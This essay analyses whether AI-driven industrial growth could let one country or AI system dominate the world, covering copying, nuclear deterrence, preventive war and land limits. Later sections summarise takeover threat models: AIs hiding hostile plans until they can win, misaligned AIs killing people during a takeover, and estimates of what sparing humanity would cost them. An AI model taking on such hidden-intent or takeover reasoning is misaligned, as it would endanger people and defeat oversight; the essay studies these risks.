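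No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would have to work out for itself what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that ending trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government that wanted dominance badly enough might accept the loss. It could also separate its economy from the others gradually.

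Davidson does not discuss the problem of land. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of the world's 18 TW of energy use, and other countries' use stays at 13.5 TW. To reach 90% of the total, the United States would need about 120 TW, which thin solar panels could supply from a third of its land. To reach 99%, it would need more than 1,300 TW, and the panels would cover over three and a half times its area. It could therefore dominate the world's industry from its own territory, but to reach 99% it would have to build at sea, in space or on other countries' land. Nuclear power would take far less land, but its waste heat would warm every other country too.

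Davidson's second argument is that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might not be able to claim much more than 60% of space, because other countries would know what was at stake and would probably send their own machines.

Davidson also considers a single company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a temporary monopoly on the best AI. Nine doublings would take it past the world's $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasted only nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month. Davidson first thought this unlikely, because he expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later called it more plausible, since AI software might improve a great deal before the nine months began.

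### Copying the leader

Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries can copy new technology more easily than the leader can invent it. This is partly why China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades. The leader's own companies would also help its rivals. If American AI systems could tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, American companies would make a lot of money by selling that advice, and the robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales.

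Readers debated this under *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a repost of the essay. One reader argued that copying happens at human speed. If AI made one country's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, and the product would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too. The reader then said that AI six months behind the leader's might be far too weak, and that the leader might sabotage its rivals to keep them behind. Davidson accepted that copying could be too slow in that case, but thought the others could catch up if industrial growth continued for years after AI software stopped improving quickly.

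Much of the disagreement is about how long copying takes compared with a doubling. If a rival copies everything after a fixed delay and is otherwise equal, the leader's advantage settles at:

ratio of outputs = 2^(copying delay / doubling time)

If a rival copies the leader with a six-month delay, the leader produces 1.4 times as much as the rival when output doubles every year, and 64 times as much when it doubles every month. Binder's essay puts the doubling time of a whole economy at roughly one to two years, which gives a ratio of 1.2 to 1.4. Even at four months, the fast end of the range in his technical series, the ratio would be only 2.8. On those figures, copying would prevent one country from outgrowing the world, though even a gap that small could be dangerous in a war.

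The country that leads in AI might not lead in industry. In the 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. Such a state might find it easier to hold down consumption and override local objections to new factories.

### What an economic lead can buy

A country with far more industry than its rivals could build far more weapons. In Binder's view, such a country would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small population would no longer keep a country weak.

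In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that massive growth would let a country conquer a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion. Fearon concludes that massive growth gives no "meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary", at least for taking territory.

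Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, made the same point to Davidson in an exchange that Davidson posted under *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither country. Davidson admitted that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and might eventually be able to destroy or block a rival's nuclear forces. The podcast with MacAskill suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology.

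Fearon thinks a disarming strike would remain very unlikely to work. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at once, using a system it could never test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. This argument is strong for the next few doublings of industry but weaker after ten, when a leader might have a thousand times its present industry and a rival that had not grown would have the same submarines.

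Nuclear deterrence also does little for countries without nuclear weapons, unless an ally protects them. The Sahara, the Arabian desert and the Australian outback are all in countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an early adopter take territory from a non-nuclear opponent. Some of the best land for solar power is therefore among the easiest for a leading country to seize.

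### Attacking before the balance shifts

A country that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight while it can still win. Bargaining theory can be used to analyze this incentive, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the theory to people and AI. In its simplest form, each side gets what it could expect without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves.

Suppose two equal countries are dividing territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that value. Each has an even chance of winning what remains, so each expects 40 from a war. A deal saves the 20, and splitting it equally gives each country 50. One country then grows until its chance of winning is 80%. It now expects 64 from a war and its rival expects 16, so a new deal gives them 74 and 26. If the rival foresees this, it has to choose between fighting at once, with an expected 40, and waiting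 for a deal worth 26.

The growing country could prevent the war by promising that its rival would always keep at least 40, but the rival has to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it to trample them, a credible promise might require technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, a credible promise would be easier to make, because it would only have to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

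The leader would give up little growth by promising to leave a rival 40% of the land. If industry doubled every year, the formula for sparing farmland implies that the leader would reach its limit less than nine months earlier. But the leader could break its promise later, when the rival could no longer do anything about it.

Nuclear weapons change the example by making war more destructive. If war would destroy 80 of the 100, fighting at once brings the rival only 10, while waiting brings 44. This may partly explain why *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The paper also finds that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In the first case, the leader attacks because it fears that others will catch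 up.

Such attacks depend on what leaders expect. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about how fast AGI is coming matter more for stability than the actual speed. A government that wrongly believed its rival's industry would soon double every month might attack years before land ran short, or even if it was never going to.

### How long the fighting itself might last

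Past wars have varied too much in length to give a useful prediction. In May 2026, 74 days into the war in Iran, Free Range Stats used historical data to estimate the total length of a war that had already lasted that long. The median was 261 days, but the 80% prediction interval ran from 95 to 1,752 days, or almost five years. Abroad Review's *how do wars end* counts 52 wars between states from 1946 to 2023, in which fighting ended 72 times. Diplomacy ended it 33 times, and the other 39 times one side won or the fighting petered out.

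Fast growth would make a war's length matter more. If one side's industry doubled yearly and the other's stood still, the ratio of the first to the second would rise by about two-thirds in 261 days and 28-fold in 1,752 days. A side that could hold out for a few years while its factories multiplied would probably win, so the other side would try to end the war quickly or bomb the factories.

It also matters when each side switches from building factories to building weapons. If a side knows when it will have to fight, and its factories can make either machines or weapons, it ends up with the most weapons by reinvesting everything until:

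time before the fight = 1 / growth rate

A side whose industry doubles every year would switch from expanding industry to making weapons about 17 months before the fight. With three years to prepare, it would have about 40% more weapons than if it had started making them immediately. If its industry doubled every four weeks, it would switch only 40 days before the fight. A fast-growing side could therefore look peaceful until shortly before a war, which would make its rivals more nervous. It would also be vulnerable to a surprise attack until it switched.

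AI systems that planned to fight people might wait for the same reason. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky argues that the outcome would depend on how many AIs there were and what resources they had, relative to humans. He compares the AIs to rebels who wait until they see a real chance of winning, after which fighting starts quickly. On this view, most of the conflict would look like ordinary economic growth, and people would build most of the AIs' strength because it was profitable.

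Some wars with machines could also last longer. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes states that program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each attack sets off another, and the machines keep fighting even as the people they were defending die. Human armies eventually run out of soldiers or willingness to fight, but an automated army would continue until it ran out of factories or someone with the authority ordered it to stop.

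### What it would cost AI systems to spare people

If AI systems won control, people's survival would depend on how much the AIs were willing to give up for them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act badly against their developers' intentions, have taken practically all power. By default, their industry would kill everyone, for example by heating the planet or using up the living world for materials. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the industry's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

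This is less than the eight months it would take to spare all farmland if industry doubled every year, because Greenblatt does not assume that people would keep their farms. The AIs could put people in shelters and destroy everything outside. Leaving the Earth livable would take longer. In reply to a reader, he guessed that it would take less than three years and probably less than one.

Food supply is a partial check on the lower figure. If industry doubled every year, supplying the 5 TW for food factories after five doublings of world energy use would set it back by about five days. Building shelters and moving everyone into them would take longer, but a month seems possible for an industry that large. Supplying the 5 TW from today's 18 TW would set industry back by nearly six months, so the AIs would lose much less time if they left the farms alone until industry had grown.

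Greenblatt estimates that, in the long run, a delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Distant galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands, so AIs that start later can reach slightly fewer of them. If the reachable region shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a one-year delay would lose a ten-billionth of it. This applies only to AIs that plan to leave the Earth and can wait. An industry that stayed on land would end up 36% smaller if it permanently spared all farms.

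He names three situations in which a slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a lot to them. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or they might never get round to it, as people and organisations often fail to do small, easy things they mildly want to do.

The race seems the most worrying of these, because it could happen even if none of the AIs were hostile or careless. If each AI's industry doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month would end up half the size of an equal rival that kept growing. It could then lose everything, whereas a single AI in full control would lose almost nothing from the same pause.

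### Whether slight concern would be enough

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but he gives numbers for each step. All of them assume that a takeover has happened.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Share of people it kills on average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 4% | – |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | 5% | 25% |
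| All causes | about 25% | about 50% |

The estimate for industry starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough. Multiplying these gives about 70%, which is then adjusted because some AIs might care more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly.

One reader objected that an AI that cared slightly about people might not leave them even a slight share of resources. Even a billionth of everything could be an entire galaxy, and an AI might want the galaxy more than it wanted people to survive. The reader compared this with someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

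Greenblatt answered that he meant a stronger kind of concern, enough for an AI to give up a billionth of its resources. He thinks such concern is quite natural. He argued that even people who mostly try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

He and the other person were discussing different motives, but his answer doesn't establish that AIs would have the one he means. People's reluctance to kill for a galaxy comes from human evolution and upbringing, and a machine might not share it. Greenblatt thinks other civilisations might also pay AIs to keep people alive, which is even harder to assess. Another reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in Greenblatt's first step lowers the result from about 70% to 12%. The estimate of what AIs would give up by sparing people is therefore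 much better supported than the estimate of how likely they are to do it.

The table also shows a danger besides conflict over resources. AIs might kill many people to make a takeover more likely to succeed, or in failed attempts at one. This would happen while people could still resist, which could be long before industry needed farmland. Even if sparing people afterwards would take few resources, that would not protect anyone from being killed earlier.

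### Deaths that nobody intended

People could also lose their food supply without a takeover or a war. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which nobody means to kill anyone. Language models take over business correspondence, household robots become common, and some countries give robots legal rights. From 2030, robots do most jobs and are the main customers, so companies increasingly make goods for machines. People become a minority of both consumers and voters.

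In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment becomes more profitable than growing food. Food runs short, and in some places pollution that does not affect machines makes people ill. People protest but have no economic or political power, and robots kill those who turn violent. Within a few years after farming ends worldwide, most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects.

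The economics is plausible, but farming disappears very early in the story. Farming would become unprofitable everywhere only if industry were already very large or people had become too poor to pay for food.

An industry that large could feed everyone with less than 1% of its energy. The deaths in the story therefore result more from politics than from a lack of land or energy. It is odd that the robots in the story pledge their earnings to charity but none of the money goes to feeding people. Still, a famine can happen without anyone wanting one. A government that waited for clear evidence of a food shortage could be too late to build food factories.

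### Whether scarcity sets the length at all

If one side grows much faster than the other, the conflict would probably be over before farmland ran short. Industry that filled the deserts and scrub first would need about six and a half doublings to reach the farms. If two sides started equal and only one grew, it would be about a hundred times larger than the other by then. The weaker side would have had strong reason to fight or make a deal years earlier. The shortage of farmland would affect how the winner treated the loser, but it would come too late to affect how long the conflict lasted.

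If two sides grew at the same speed and both could still expand, conquest would gain them little. Even if one captured all of an equal rival's factories undamaged, it would only double in size, which it could do in a year by building its own. A war that lasted longer than a year or destroyed many factories would leave the winner smaller than if it had stayed at peace.

That reason for peace would weaken as land ran out. Once neither side could grow on its own territory, taking the other's land would be the only way to double again, and the gain would be permanent. Rivals who had been at peace throughout the years of fast growth could then go to war. They could avoid this by agreeing on borders and heat quotas while there was still room to expand. At that stage, leaving the other its share would delay each side's growth by only a few months.
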